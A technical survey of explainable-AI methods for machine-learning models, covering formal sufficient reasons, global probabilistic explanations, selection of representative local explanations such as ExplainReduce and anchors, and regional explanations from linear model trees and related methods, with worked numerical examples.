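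A single prediction can have a very large number of minimal reasons. Suppose a model approves anyone who meets at least ten of 20 conditions. For an applicant who meets all 20, any ten conditions form a minimal sufficient reason, so there are 184,756 such reasons. These are all the same size, but in a less regular model their sizes may differ, and the smallest may be hard to find among so many.

For neural networks, the global task is easier than the local one but still coNP-complete. A program can solve it with one call per feature to a verification tool, software that proves properties of networks. These calls can be slow, but Bassan and colleagues argue that the local task would take exponentially many.

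However, the single global answer is often of little use. It can leave out a feature only if that feature never affects any prediction. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) points out that the answer therefore often contains nearly every feature, as it does in the loan example.

### Why averaging over inputs helps

Their remedy is the probabilistic version. For the loan model, the next table shows how often a random applicant who has the same values for the fixed features as a given applicant gets the same decision. The loan rule has the same logical form as one of their counterexamples.

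| Fixed features | Approved applicant with all three advantages | Rejected applicant with a high income only | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 62.5% | 53.1% |
| Income | 50% | 50% | 56.3% |
| Guarantor | 50% | 75% | 56.3% |
| Record | 75% | 100% | 81.3% |
| Income, guarantor | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Income, record | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Guarantor, record | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
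| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Fixing more features can make a decision less certain. For the rejected applicant, fixing income lowers the probability of rejection from 62.5% to 50%, because this applicant has a high income and high-income applicants get loans more often than others.

Fixing a feature never lowers the average across all applicants. Fixing income changes the figure by 12.5 points for each of the eight applicants, raising it for five and lowering it for three. Among the four with a high income, the figure rises for two and falls for two, so the changes cancel out. Among the four with a low income, fixing income makes rejection more likely, which raises the figure for the three applicants the model rejects and lowers it for the one it approves.

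Bassan and colleagues (2026) prove that the global value is monotone, meaning that it never falls when a feature joins the set, for any distribution of inputs. With yes-or-no features and two outputs, the gain within each group of inputs that agree on the features already fixed is

2 × P₁ × P₀ × (g₁ − g₀)²

where P₁ and P₀ are the shares of the group with and without the new feature, and g₁ and g₀ are their approval rates. A square cannot be negative, so neither can the gain. For income in the loan example it is 2 × ½ × ½ × (½ − ¼)² = 1/32, or 3.1 percentage points.

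If the features are independent, the global value is also supermodular, which means that a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one within it. Income adds 3.1 points on its own, 6.3 after the record, and 12.5 after the record and the guarantor. The local gains for the approved applicant in the table do not follow this pattern. They are 12.5, 25 and 0 points.

Supermodularity can fail when features depend on each other. Bassan and colleagues give an example with two correlated features, where the model uses only the first. Fixing the second feature alone still raises the average from 52% to 60%, but fixing it adds nothing once the first is fixed. A global explanation may therefore include a feature that the model ignores, because it is correlated with one the model uses.

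### From monotonicity to fast algorithms

The global value is monotone, meaning that removing features never raises it, so a simple procedure works. The procedure starts with all features, repeatedly drops the one whose removal lowers the value least, and stops when any further removal would push the value below δ. No smaller subset of the result can then reach δ. With a local value, dropping two features can restore a score that dropping either one would lower, so the procedure may stop too early.

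For decision trees with independent features, this procedure runs in polynomial time, while finding a minimal local δ-sufficient reason for the same trees is NP-hard. If a fixed dataset replaces the distribution of inputs, the global procedure also runs in polynomial time for any model that makes predictions quickly. A program can then compute the average by comparing all pairs of records, which is about a million pairs for a dataset of 1,000 records.

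For neural networks and random forests, the local task stays NP-hard even when the dataset contains a single record. The proof encodes a hard logic problem in the mixtures of that record and the input being explained, which is not in the dataset. This makes the comparison with the global task somewhat uneven, because the global average covers only inputs in the dataset.

Finding the smallest possible set of features is harder than finding one from which no feature can be dropped. With a fixed dataset and independent features, adding the most useful feature at each step gives a global set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. That factor depends on the dataset and on how the features interact. For a single prediction, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP.

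When exceptions are allowed, the answer is also no longer unique. At δ = 85%, the loan model has two equally small global explanations, one using income and record and the other using guarantor and record. In the worst case, the number of minimal sets grows exponentially with the number of features, as it does for local reasons.

All these hardness results concern guarantees for every input. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) avoids them by settling for a weaker guarantee. Its algorithm has to succeed only for most inputs, and its sets have to be small relative to the model's average, not the smallest for the given input. It explains a prediction by following one path through a decision tree that approximates the model, without building the rest of the tree. If every path has 20 questions, the full tree has 1,048,576 endpoints, but one explanation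 takes only 20 steps. The method assumes yes-or-no features with all combinations equally likely. Under those conditions, good local explanations usually take little computation, and they all agree with one global tree, even if that tree is far too large to read.

### A search that goes beyond the dataset

In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) object to relying on a fixed dataset because, in high dimensions, it covers a negligible part of the input space. One of their test cases is a credit dataset with 1,000 applicants and 20 yes-or-no features. Those features allow 1,048,576 combinations, so the dataset contains less than 0.1% of them. An explanation fitted to so few inputs may miss feature interactions that appear elsewhere in the input space.

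They fix the maximum number of features, k, and look for the set with the highest average agreement. Their method writes the model's output, coded as +1 or −1, as a Fourier expansion, a sum of terms that each depend on a particular group of features. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1. If W is the sum of the squares for all terms that involve only features in the set, the average agreement is exactly

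(1 + W) / 2

For the loan model, the constant term contributes 1/16 and the credit-record term contributes 9/16, so the record alone scores (1 + 10/16) / 2 = 81.25%, as in the table.

The algorithm queries the model on inputs it chooses to find the large coefficients, skipping whole families of terms whose combined weight is small. It then discards features with little influence and tries every set of up to k of the rest. With high probability, the result is within a chosen margin ε of the best possible agreement. The running time is polynomial in the number of features and in (ck/ε)^k, where c is the largest number of values a feature can take. It therefore grows fairly slowly as features are added to the data, but quickly as more of them are allowed in the explanation. With yes-or-no features, each additional feature allowed in the explanation roughly quadruples the number of queries.

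Koriche and Bounia compared the Fourier method with a greedy one that adds the best single feature at each step. The greedy method fails when features matter only in combination. For example, if the output depends on whether the number of "yes" values among certain features is odd or even, no single feature helps predict it. On such functions with at least two relevant features, the greedy method found the best set in 7 of 120 runs, while the Fourier method always found it.

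The Fourier and greedy methods reached similar agreement on neural networks trained on nine public datasets. The Fourier method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy method in 211, but the worst greedy result was only 1.8 percentage points below the best agreement. With five features in the explanation, the Fourier method took between 4 and 41 minutes per run, while the greedy method took a fraction of a second. The greedy method seems good enough for most tabular datasets like these.

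The Fourier method also has a problem with coverage, because it assumes that features are independent and that every combination can occur. For COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the best three tests were whether a person is over 31, has more than two prior offences, and is under 25. Two of the eight possible combinations count towards the average even though they describe people who are both over 31 and under 25, which is impossible.

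### What a set of features leaves out

For the credit data, the best three tests were whether the applicant has no checking account, whether the loan runs for more than 18 months and whether savings are below 100. This explanation shows which features matter most, but not whether a longer loan helps or hurts an applicant. Two randomly chosen applicants with the same results on all three tests still get different predictions from the model 24.7% of the time.

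To predict the model's output from such a set of features, a reader also needs the usual output for each combination of their values. Three yes-or-no features have eight combinations. Four features with five values each have 5⁴ = 625. A computer can easily store and search that many, but it is far more than a person can hold in working memory, so an explanation that takes little computation can still be very hard to remember.

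Sometimes the combinations follow a simple pattern. One sentence can describe all eight outcomes of the loan model, but finding that sentence is a separate task from searching for features.

Each local sufficient reason comes with an outcome. "Applicants with a high income and a clean record are approved" is a rule that a reader can apply to other applicants, and four such rules cover the whole loan model. But the number of rules can also be very large. In the model that requires ten of 20 conditions, each combination of ten needs its own rule, so covering all approvals takes 184,756 rules. The global sufficient reason for that model is the list of all 20 conditions, which omits the fact a reader needs, that any ten are enough.

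## Reducing hundreds of local explanations to a few

Local explanations of similar inputs are often interchangeable. Two similar houses may get slightly different factors, although either set would price both houses well. A large collection of explanations can therefore contain many near-duplicates, and a smaller one may explain the same predictions just as well. The main ways to reduce it are to average the explanations, pick a few representatives, or merge similar ones into broader ones.

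### Averaging

Averaging local explanations fails when a feature has opposite effects on different inputs. Suppose a model prices houses using only two features, whether there is a pool and whether the climate is warm. A pool adds $10k in a warm climate and subtracts $10k in a cold one. Climate has no other effect, and all four combinations are equally common.

| House | Pool's effect on the price | SHAP value for the pool feature |
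|---|---|---|
| Pool, warm climate | +$10k | +$2.5k |
| Pool, cold climate | −$10k | −$2.5k |
| No pool, warm climate | none | −$2.5k |
| No pool, cold climate | none | +$2.5k |

Among houses with a pool, the SHAP values for the pool average zero. They also average zero over all four houses, as they would in any model with independent features, because SHAP values measure differences from the average prediction.

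Analysts usually average the absolute values instead. Here that gives $2.5k, which shows that pools matter but not whether they raise or lower the price. A model in which a pool adds $5k in every climate would give the same figure.

*A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation Engineering* (2023) describes the alternative of combining the SHAP values of many inputs in one plot, which keeps the local detail. With one dot per house, coloured by climate, a reader could see the two groups of pool owners. But the plot contains as many values as the separate explanations did, and someone has to think of colouring the dots by climate.

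### Picking representatives

The paper that introduced LIME also proposed a way to choose which explanations to show, called submodular pick. Ribeiro and colleagues assume that a person is willing to read only B explanations. They collect the absolute weights of all the explanations in a table W, with a row for each explained input and a column for each feature, and give feature j the importance

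I_j = √( Σᵢ |W_ij| )

where the sum runs over all explained inputs. The score of a set of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them. Submodular pick adds the explanation that raises the score most, then the next, until it has B of them. An explanation that only repeats features the reader has already seen adds nothing.

One test of submodular pick used two classifiers that tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One classifier had learned to rely on email headers and the names of frequent posters, and the other was trained on cleaned data. The first scored higher on the usual test data, with 94.0% against 88.6%. On web pages from elsewhere it scored lower, with 57.3% against 69.0%. Online workers saw explanations for six documents, with at most six words in each, and had to say which classifier would do better in the real world.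 They chose correctly more often when submodular pick selected the documents than when they were selected at random. In another experiment, workers marked words for the worse classifier to ignore. Over three rounds they removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random selection, and the classifiers improved more with submodular pick.

Submodular pick, however, covers features rather than inputs. This suits text, where each explanation mentions a few words out of thousands. It would be nearly useless for the house prices, because a single explanation with four nonzero factors already covers all four features, and every later pick adds no coverage. Submodular pick also uses absolute values, so after it picks an explanation in which a pool raises the price, it treats one in which a pool lowers the price as a repeat.

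### Covering inputs instead of features

Explanations can instead be chosen by which inputs they describe accurately. An explanation covers an input if its error on that input is within a given tolerance. The task is then to find the k explanations that together cover the most inputs.

Suppose there are six inputs and three explanations. E1 covers inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, E2 covers 1, 2 and 5, and E3 covers 3, 4 and 6. If only two explanations can be chosen, the greedy method starts with E1 because it covers the most inputs. Either of the others then adds only one new input, for a total of five. The best choice is E2 and E3, which together cover all six.

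Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, but the greedy result cannot be arbitrarily bad. Suppose the best k explanations cover M inputs. Whatever the greedy method has covered so far, those k explanations could together make up the whole shortfall from M, so at least one of them makes up a k-th of it. The greedy method picks an explanation that adds at least as much. Each pick thus closes at least a k-th of the remaining gap, and after k picks the method has covered at least

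1 − (1 − 1/k)^k

of what the best set covers. That is 75% for two picks and 67% for five. For any k it is more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. In the example the greedy method reached five sixths, or 83%.

By the same reasoning, if five explanations could cover all 500 inputs, the greedy method would need at most 28. This guarantee is only relative to the best set that can be chosen from the available explanations. If each explanation is accurate on only a few inputs, even the best small set will leave most inputs uncovered.

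### Anchors

LIME explanations do not make clear which inputs they apply to, and picking a few of them does not solve this problem. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that judges whether a film review is positive. In "This movie is not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight. A reader who applied that weight to a review containing "not good" would be misled.

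An anchor is a rule that nearly settles the prediction, such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the prediction is positive". For a rule A made for an input x, two measurements accompany it:

precision = Pr( f(z) = f(x), given that A applies to z )

coverage = Pr( A applies to z )

where z is a randomly generated input. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95 and, among the rules that reach it, prefer the one with the largest coverage. An anchor is much like a local δ-sufficient reason, except that it can use conditions such as "credit score of at most 649" as well as exact values.

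The search begins with a rule that has no conditions. It tries adding each property of the input in turn, generates inputs that satisfy the longer rule and counts how often the model gives the same prediction. It keeps the most precise candidate and repeats until the samples give enough confidence that the precision is high enough. To reduce the number of model queries, it draws most of its samples for the candidates that could still be the most precise.

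For a lending model made of 400 decision trees, one anchor predicts a bad loan whenever the applicant's credit score is at most 649. Another predicts a good loan for scores between 649 and 699 and loan amounts between $5,400 and $10,000. An applicant with a score of 680 who wants $20,000 satisfies neither rule, so a reader can see that these anchors don't cover the case. In the paper's user study, people applied anchors to new inputs more accurately than they applied linear explanations.

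Coverage depends on how the method generates inputs. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues drew inputs from real records, so coverage estimates the share of the data to which an explanation applies. For text, they replaced words in the review with similar ones, so 20% coverage means the explanation applies to 20% of the variations on that review. The share of all reviews it applies to could be far smaller.

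Some predictions have no useful anchor. Those close to the boundary between two outcomes may need long rules that apply to few other inputs. The Alan Turing Institute warns that the search for an anchor can fail if the precision requirement is too strict, and that cutting continuous features into ranges can create arbitrary thresholds. Ribeiro and colleagues say that their anchors explain only part of the input space. Koriche and Bounia avoid this gap by using one set of features as the anchor for every input, but the reader then needs the outcome for each combination of those features' values.

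### Merging rules

Rules have the advantage that a program can combine two of them into a broader one. *GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) starts with one rule for each explained input and repeatedly merges the most similar ones. It measures the similarity of two rules by dividing the number of records that both cover by the number that at least one covers.

If E1, E2 and E3 were rules, E1 would share two of five inputs with each of the others, a similarity of 0.4, while E2 and E3 would share none. GLocalX tries to merge the most similar rules first, so it would start with E1 and one of the others. The best cover, however, consists of E2 and E3, which explain different inputs.

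A merged rule may apply to records that neither original rule covered, so GLocalX tests each merge on a batch of data. It accepts the merge only if the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards faithfulness and penalizes complexity, does not get worse. If the closest pair of rules fails, it tries the next closest. When no merge passes, it stops and keeps only the most faithful rules for each outcome, up to a limit the user sets. Dropping the others shortens the list but can leave some inputs without a rule.

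*CFIRE* (2025) builds new rules from local explanations, which need not be rules themselves. It finds groups of features that are often important together and forms rules that use only those features. Its tests covered 50 accurate models per task, because equally accurate models can work differently and a method that summarizes one of them well might fail on another.

### ExplainReduce

The most thorough test of picking comes from Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*. Their method accepts any local explanation that can produce a prediction for a new input, such as a linear formula or a rule, and it handles both numerical predictions and classes. They call the few explanations it selects a proxy set.

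It first generates the local explanations and fills in a loss matrix, with a row for each explanation and a column for each record. L_ij is the error of explanation i on record j, measured against the model's prediction. It then only has to choose which rows, and therefore which explanations, to keep.

The objective determines which local explanations are good choices, as a small loss matrix shows. Its errors are in thousands of dollars, and the tolerance is 20.

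| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 | House 4 | Coverage | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 200 | 75% | 53.75 |
| Explanation B | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0% | 40 |

Explanation A has the better coverage and B has the lower average error. Seppäläinen and colleagues therefore define three objectives. One maximizes coverage, counting a record as covered if at least one proxy is accurate enough on it. Another minimizes the average error when each record uses its best proxy. The balanced objective maximizes

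λ × coverage + (1 − λ) × (L₀ − L) / L₀

where L is the average error of the proxy set, L₀ is a baseline error and λ is set to 0.5.

The greedy method has the 1 − 1/e guarantee for all three, but for the average error the guarantee covers only the reduction from the baseline, so the remaining error can still be far from the optimum. If the baseline error is 100 and the best proxy set lowers it to 10, the greedy method is guaranteed to achieve only 63% of that 90-point reduction. Its error could be as high as 43, more than four times the optimum.

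The greedy algorithm did much better in practice. Seppäläinen and colleagues compared it with the true optimum on four datasets by choosing five out of 100 LIME explanations, which can be done in about 75 million ways. On average, the greedy sets covered 78% to 86% of the records, and the best possible sets covered 80% to 87%. The greedy sets' average error was 1.25 to 2.1 times the optimum on the same records, but at most 1.2 times the optimum on new records.

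The main experiments used 12 datasets, six for predicting numbers and six for predicting classes. The datasets range from 2,059 used cars to 266,421 simulated particle collisions. The models include random forests, neural networks and boosted trees. The local explanations came from LIME, SHAP, methods that use the model's slope, and SLISEMAP, which fits explanations to real records and arranges similar ones close together on a map.

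In most of these datasets, about five proxies were as faithful on new records as the full set of 500 local explanations, and sometimes more faithful. Adding more proxies helped little. For a model with four features, using five proxies would reduce 2,500 numbers to 25. The 500 explanations were a random sample, so nobody has to explain every record first.

Five explanations can do better than the 500 they were chosen from. The comparison used new records, and each received the explanation of its closest training record. An explanation that fits one record closely may do badly on its neighbours, as Li and colleagues found with very narrow neighbourhoods. The proxies had to fit many records to be selected, which probably filtered out the worst of these explanations.

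In a synthetic dataset of four groups, each with its own linear formula, the proxies closely matched the four formulas, and most new records were assigned the right one. In the particle-collision data, the task was to tell whether a spray of particles came from a quark or a gluon. Four proxies gave results consistent with physics, in which wider sprays point to gluons. An earlier analysis of the same data had grouped the local explanations into five clusters and averaged each cluster, with similar results. So averaging can work if explanations that disagree are separated first.

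Seppäläinen and colleagues also compared the balanced version of ExplainReduce with submodular pick, GLocalX and an integer-programming method that covers all records within a fixed distance of a chosen explanation. ExplainReduce matched or beat them in nearly every comparison, though GLocalX did slightly better on a telescope dataset. ExplainReduce and submodular pick took seconds, while the other two took hundreds or thousands of seconds. The comparison with GLocalX provides little evidence about quality, because the local rules predicted so poorly that every method could match the full set with very few of them.

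### When one formula does better

The Adult dataset, a standard test with census records of 48,842 people, is an exception to the usual advantage of local explanations. The model being explained is a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. A single global linear model had a lower average error on new records than the full set of local explanations. However, it was accurate enough for only about 60% of the training records, while the local explanations and the proxy sets drawn from them were accurate enough for a larger share.

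These results are compatible because, as the small loss matrix illustrates, a global formula that is moderately wrong for many people can have a lower average error than local formulas that are nearly right for most people and badly wrong for a few. The two figures also come from different tests. Coverage is measured using the best explanation for each training record, whereas a new record has to use the explanation assigned to its nearest training record, which may not fit.

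The better choice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a rough idea of the model might take the global formula, which is also much shorter. A low average error is of little use to an applicant asking about one decision, who would want to know whether the explanation holds in their case.

Coverage also depends on the tolerance, which ExplainReduce sets by default at the 30th percentile of the model's errors on the training data. A less accurate model therefore gets a looser tolerance and is easier to cover, which makes coverage hard to compare between models.

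### Concepts in image classifiers

Nearly all of the evidence above comes from tabular data. For images, pixel-based explanations rarely carry over from one picture to another. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) instead use concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". They represent each concept as a direction in the model's internal activity and can erase it from an image's representation. One type of explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all others are erased. For some images of ships, "harbour" alone is enough. The other type is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction.

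Canizales and colleagues try to explain a behaviour, meaning a group of images with the same outcome, such as all the cats a model recognizes or all the lakes it mistakes for pasture. A single image can have thousands of valid explanations, which they consider too many for an analyst to take in, so they used the greedy method to pick those that apply to the most images. They tried three ways of erasing concepts. For each of the four behaviours they report in detail, the best way needed at most five explanations to cover every image, and the second best needed at most ten.

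A few explanations applied to a large share of the images, while many others applied to only a handful each. Explanations with one or two concepts usually applied to more images than longer explanations did.

The result is encouraging, but one behaviour is a small part of what a model does. A classifier with ten classes has ten kinds of correct answer and 90 possible kinds of confusion. If each kind needed five explanations, the correct answers alone would require 50, unless some classes could share explanations. Sharing seems unlikely to help much, because the coverage of individual explanations dropped sharply when Canizales and colleagues mixed several behaviours. They also left out images for which one of the erasure methods changed the prediction before any concept had been erased.

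An explanation can apply to many inputs and still make little sense. For satellite images of annual crops, the most widely applicable explanations included "fairy" and "coal". This could mean that the model relies on something irrelevant, or that the directions don't represent the concepts they are named after.

### Rules for networks of papers, and events in time series

In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) summarize models that assign scientific papers to topics using the words in each paper and in the papers linked to it by citations. For every paper, they compute a minimal set of words that guarantees the prediction. They then train a decision tree on these sets and read one rule from each path.

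| Dataset | Papers | Rules | Agreement with the model | Papers covered by the ten widest rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 77 | 90.7% | 79.8% |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 72 | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 31 | 99.9% | 98.8% |

An earlier method, LogicXGNN, produced 153 to 445 rules for the same models, and its rules matched the models' predictions on 70% to 79% of papers. So starting from minimal local explanations seems to help. But the Cora rules have about eight conditions each, about 620 in total, which is still a lot to read.

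A more serious problem with using these rules to predict the model's output is that their conditions depend on whether a word appears in a paper's local explanation, and computing that explanation requires the model's prediction. Some of the high agreement may therefore come from information about the answer already in the conditions. Someone with a new paper would have to run the model to tell which rule applies.

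For time series such as heartbeats, *L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) uses local explanations made up of events, such as a peak or a rising stretch. It merges similar events from different recordings, then picks representative recordings. On six datasets and two types of neural network, the average R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, was between 0.50 and 0.83. Merging events much more aggressively hardly changed the average R².

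That stability is weaker evidence than it appears. Mekonnen and colleagues calculate the figure by averaging how well the original local explanation fits each selected recording. Merging affects which recordings the method selects, but the figure does not measure the quality of the merged summary, so a summary that blurred important differences could get the same score.

### Which explanation applies to a new input

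Five proxies can represent a dataset even though full coverage can provably take exponentially many explanations. The proofs concern the entire input space or data constructed to be difficult, while the experiments count only records in ordinary datasets and often leave some of them uncovered. If five explanations cover 85% of the data, at least one must cover 17% or more, so the models in these experiments behave simply over large parts of their data, unlike the model in the three-spheres example.

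ExplainReduce also counts a record as covered if any proxy in the set fits it, but a reader can't tell which proxy fits without the model's prediction. Under this definition, worthless explanations could get full coverage. For example, if a model's output is always between 0 and 1, one of the five constants 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 is always within 0.1 of it, whatever the model does. The proofs avoid this problem by tying each explanation to a region where it has to hold.

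The results on new records are more convincing because the method had to select a proxy without using the model's prediction. It used the proxy assigned to the nearest training record. A computer can do this easily, but a person who has memorized five formulas would also need the training data and a way to measure distance. In raw units, a 10-year-old house of 2,000 square feet is closer to a 60-year-old house of the same size than to a 10-year-old house of 2,100 square feet. Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach has obvious limitations and advise users to choose a distance that suits their data.

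*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends that anyone who publishes local explanations also report how they define the neighbourhoods, what share of test cases has an acceptable fit, and where the local and global explanations disagree. For a proxy set, the neighbourhood definition is the hardest of these to provide. ExplainReduce selects proxies by their errors alone, regardless of where the records lie, so the houses that belong to one proxy can be scattered among those that belong to another, with no simple boundary between them.

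## Giving each region of the input space its own explanation

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, object that a collection of local linear models does not specify which model applies to which inputs. Proxy sets have the same problem. A regional explanation avoids it by including the boundary of the region it covers. If one set of factors applies to houses under 2,500 square feet and another to all other houses, a reader can tell which set to use from the size of the house.

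A boundary like this also gives every house an explanation, because every house is on one side or the other. The accuracy of that explanation depends on where the boundary is.

### Finding the boundary with a linear model tree

Bo and colleagues found their boundary with a linear model tree, in which each branch ends in a linear formula instead of a single price. *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (2020) recommends these trees because the path to a formula describes the region where it applies. Its algorithm has four steps.

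1. Choose a feature and a threshold, and divide the training inputs into those below the threshold and those at or above it.
2. Fit a separate linear formula to the complex model's predictions on each side.
3. Add up the errors of the two formulas.
4. Repeat this for every feature and every possible threshold, and keep the split with the lowest total error.

For example, suppose a model prices six houses of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 square feet at $200k, $300k, $400k, $800k, $1,100k and $1,400k. The table gives the total squared error, with prices in thousands of dollars, and leaves out splits that isolate a single house.

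| Boundary | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 53,714 |
| Between 2,000 and 3,000 sq ft | 3,000 |
| Between 3,000 and 4,000 sq ft | 0 |
| Between 4,000 and 5,000 sq ft | 27,000 |

The algorithm picks the third option, where two straight lines fit all six prices exactly. To get more regions, it splits each side again in the same way.

Trying every split is slow when there are many features. It can also favour features with many possible thresholds, which have more chances to produce a good split by luck. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four algorithms of this kind. SLIM tries every split, while GUIDE, MOB and CTree first use statistical tests to choose a feature and then look for a threshold.

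Bo and colleagues split each dataset once, at 2,500 square feet for house prices, at age 58 for heart disease and at 92 horsepower for the fuel economy of cars. They also moved each threshold by hand across most of the feature's range, and the error was lowest at the tree's original threshold.

### Base factors and additions

Two separate regional explanations can differ in every number. In the King County data, a bathroom adds $16k to the estimate for a small house and $57k for a large one, and the other factors change too. Bo and colleagues designed incremental explanations to reduce what a reader has to learn. The larger group, here the small houses, gets a set of base factors. The other group uses the same factors plus additions, as many of which as possible are zero:

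estimate = Σ (base factor + addition) × feature value

The intercept also has a base value and an addition. To fit all these numbers together, the method minimizes

Σ (estimate − model's prediction)² + λ × Σ |addition|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at zero, the result is the same as two independent regional explanations. With a very large λ, all the additions vanish and a single global explanation remains.

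The absolute value in the penalty keeps each addition at exactly zero unless it reduces the squared error by more than λ times its size. If the penalty used squared additions instead, it would be almost zero for tiny ones, and the reader would have many small numbers to learn.

The next table applies the method to the 16-year-old house with 2.5 bathrooms and 2,800 square feet from the earlier example.

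| Feature | Base factor | Addition for large houses | Contribution for this house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | $25k | none | $64k |
| Living area (thousand sq ft) | $95k | +$120k | $600k |
| Grade | $140k | none | $1,200k |
| Age (years) | $3.1k | +$0.76k | $62k |
| Intercept | −$917k | −$371k | −$1,290k |

An extra thousand square feet is worth $95k in a small house and $95k + $120k = $215k in a large one. Before rounding, the contributions add up to $667k, 3.4% above the forest's prediction of $645k. Only three of the five numbers change between the groups, so the reader learns eight numbers instead of ten.

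The lower intercept matters as much as the higher price of space. For this house, living area and age add about $348k, and the lower intercept subtracts $371k. Someone who remembered the $120k but forgot the lower intercept would overestimate the price of every large house by $371k.

Sharing factors also makes the explanation fit the small houses less well. Their base factors are all higher than in the independent regional explanation, probably because the same factors also have to fit the large houses. For the small, old house in the earlier example, the incremental explanation gives $296k and the regional one $314k, while the forest predicts $336k.

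### How much one split helps

Bo and colleagues measured the average gap between each type of explanation and the model it describes.

| Explanation | House prices | Heart disease (points of predicted risk) | Fuel economy (miles per gallon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | $68.4k | 18.2 | 1.91 |
| Incremental | $53.8k | 15.7 | 1.11 |
| Independent regional | $48.5k | 15.5 | 1.08 |
| Local | $32.4k | 8.9 | 0.53 |

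For house prices, moving from global to local explanations reduces the error by $36k. Regional explanations with one split and independent factors achieve $19.9k of that reduction, or 55%. The share is 60% for fuel economy but only 29% for heart disease. Incremental explanations, which share factors, achieve 41%, 58% and 27% respectively, so sharing makes explanations noticeably less faithful only for house prices. In the other two datasets, the difference between incremental and regional explanations is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

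The split closes 70% of the gap between global and local explanations for small houses but only 37% for large ones, a difference the overall averages don't show. For large houses, the regional explanation still misses the forest's prediction by $85.1k on average. Judging by these averages, large houses make up about 27% of the data. They seem to vary too much for one linear formula, so a second split would probably help most there.

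This comparison favours local explanations because it tests each one on the house it was made for. The same two regional formulas apply to every house, including ones the reader has never seen.

Bo and colleagues also fitted the formulas to actual sale prices, to see whether they could replace the forest. The two regional formulas were off by $138.1k on average, and the forest was off by $132.5k. Anyone willing to accept an extra $5.6k of average error could predict prices with the formulas instead and would not need to explain the forest.

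### Rules, groups and exceptions

MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), a method by Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses rules to describe both the regions and the model's behaviour in them. An outer rule defines a region, such as patients who smoke and do not exercise, and inner rules give the model's diagnosis for patients in that region. The method searches for a short set of rules that agrees with the model, covers as many inputs as possible and has little overlap. Users can choose which features define the regions, so a doctor could ask for regions based on smoking.

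These rules can overlap or leave gaps, unlike the two sides of a single boundary. If two rules apply, MUSE uses the one that agrees with the model more often. If none applies, it predicts the most common outcome among the uncovered training inputs. A reader who wants to predict the model's output for every input has to learn these conventions as well as the rules.

An explainer who chooses the features can also use that choice to mislead. *How do I fool you?* (2019) adds constraints to MUSE so that the explanation includes features the explainer wants to show and omits prohibited ones, but still agrees closely with the model. This is possible when other features carry much the same information as the omitted ones.

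Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020), in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, build a whole tree between local and global explanations with a method called MAME. At the bottom, every input has its own LIME explanation, a set of factors θᵢ. MAME adds a penalty on the differences between explanations,

β × Σ wᵢⱼ × ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖

where wᵢⱼ is larger for inputs that should have similar explanations and ‖ ‖ is the length of the difference, taken over all factors together. As β rises, explanations merge into groups and finally into one. A reader can stop at whatever level has a manageable number of groups.

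This penalty resembles the one for incremental explanations, but it applies to whole sets of factors, so two explanations either merge completely or stay apart. An incremental explanation can share the bathroom factor with another and change the living-area factor. MAME also refits each group separately at the end, so even similar groups can have different values for every factor.

MAME's groups have no stated boundary either. A new input gets the explanation of the closest training input, as with proxy sets. In data on pump failures from 2,500 oil wells, MAME found two groups with the same type of pump, and it took an expert to recognize that the two groups' pumps came from different manufacturers.

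*VINE* (Britton, 2019) presents regions as exceptions to an overall trend. For example, the trend might be that people rent more bicycles in warm weather, and the exception that temperature matters less on weekdays. For each record, VINE varies one feature, holds the others fixed and draws a curve of the model's predictions. It then groups curves with similar shapes and looks for a simple condition that describes each group. The reader learns one average curve per feature and the exceptions to it. Because VINE forms the groups before it looks for conditions, a simple condition may not describe every member of a group.

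### Splitting where features interact

Most newer methods choose the boundary and the groups together, and look for places where features interact. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the earlier example, a swimming pool raised prices in warm climates and lowered them in cold ones, so splitting the houses by climate gives two regions, and within each region a pool has the same effect on every house.

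These methods measure how much a feature's effect varies within a region:

variation = average of (effect for one input − average effect in the region)²

They try different splits, as a linear model tree does, but choose the one that reduces this variation most. In each final region, a feature can have a curve instead of a single factor, so a bend in the curve does not require another split.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) shows that several methods of this kind, including VINE, REPID, GADGET and FD-Trees, are special cases of one framework. The framework starts from the observation that explanation methods often disagree about the same model. The paper proves that if two methods differ only in how they count interactions, the interactions account for all of their disagreement, so the methods agree in regions without interactions.

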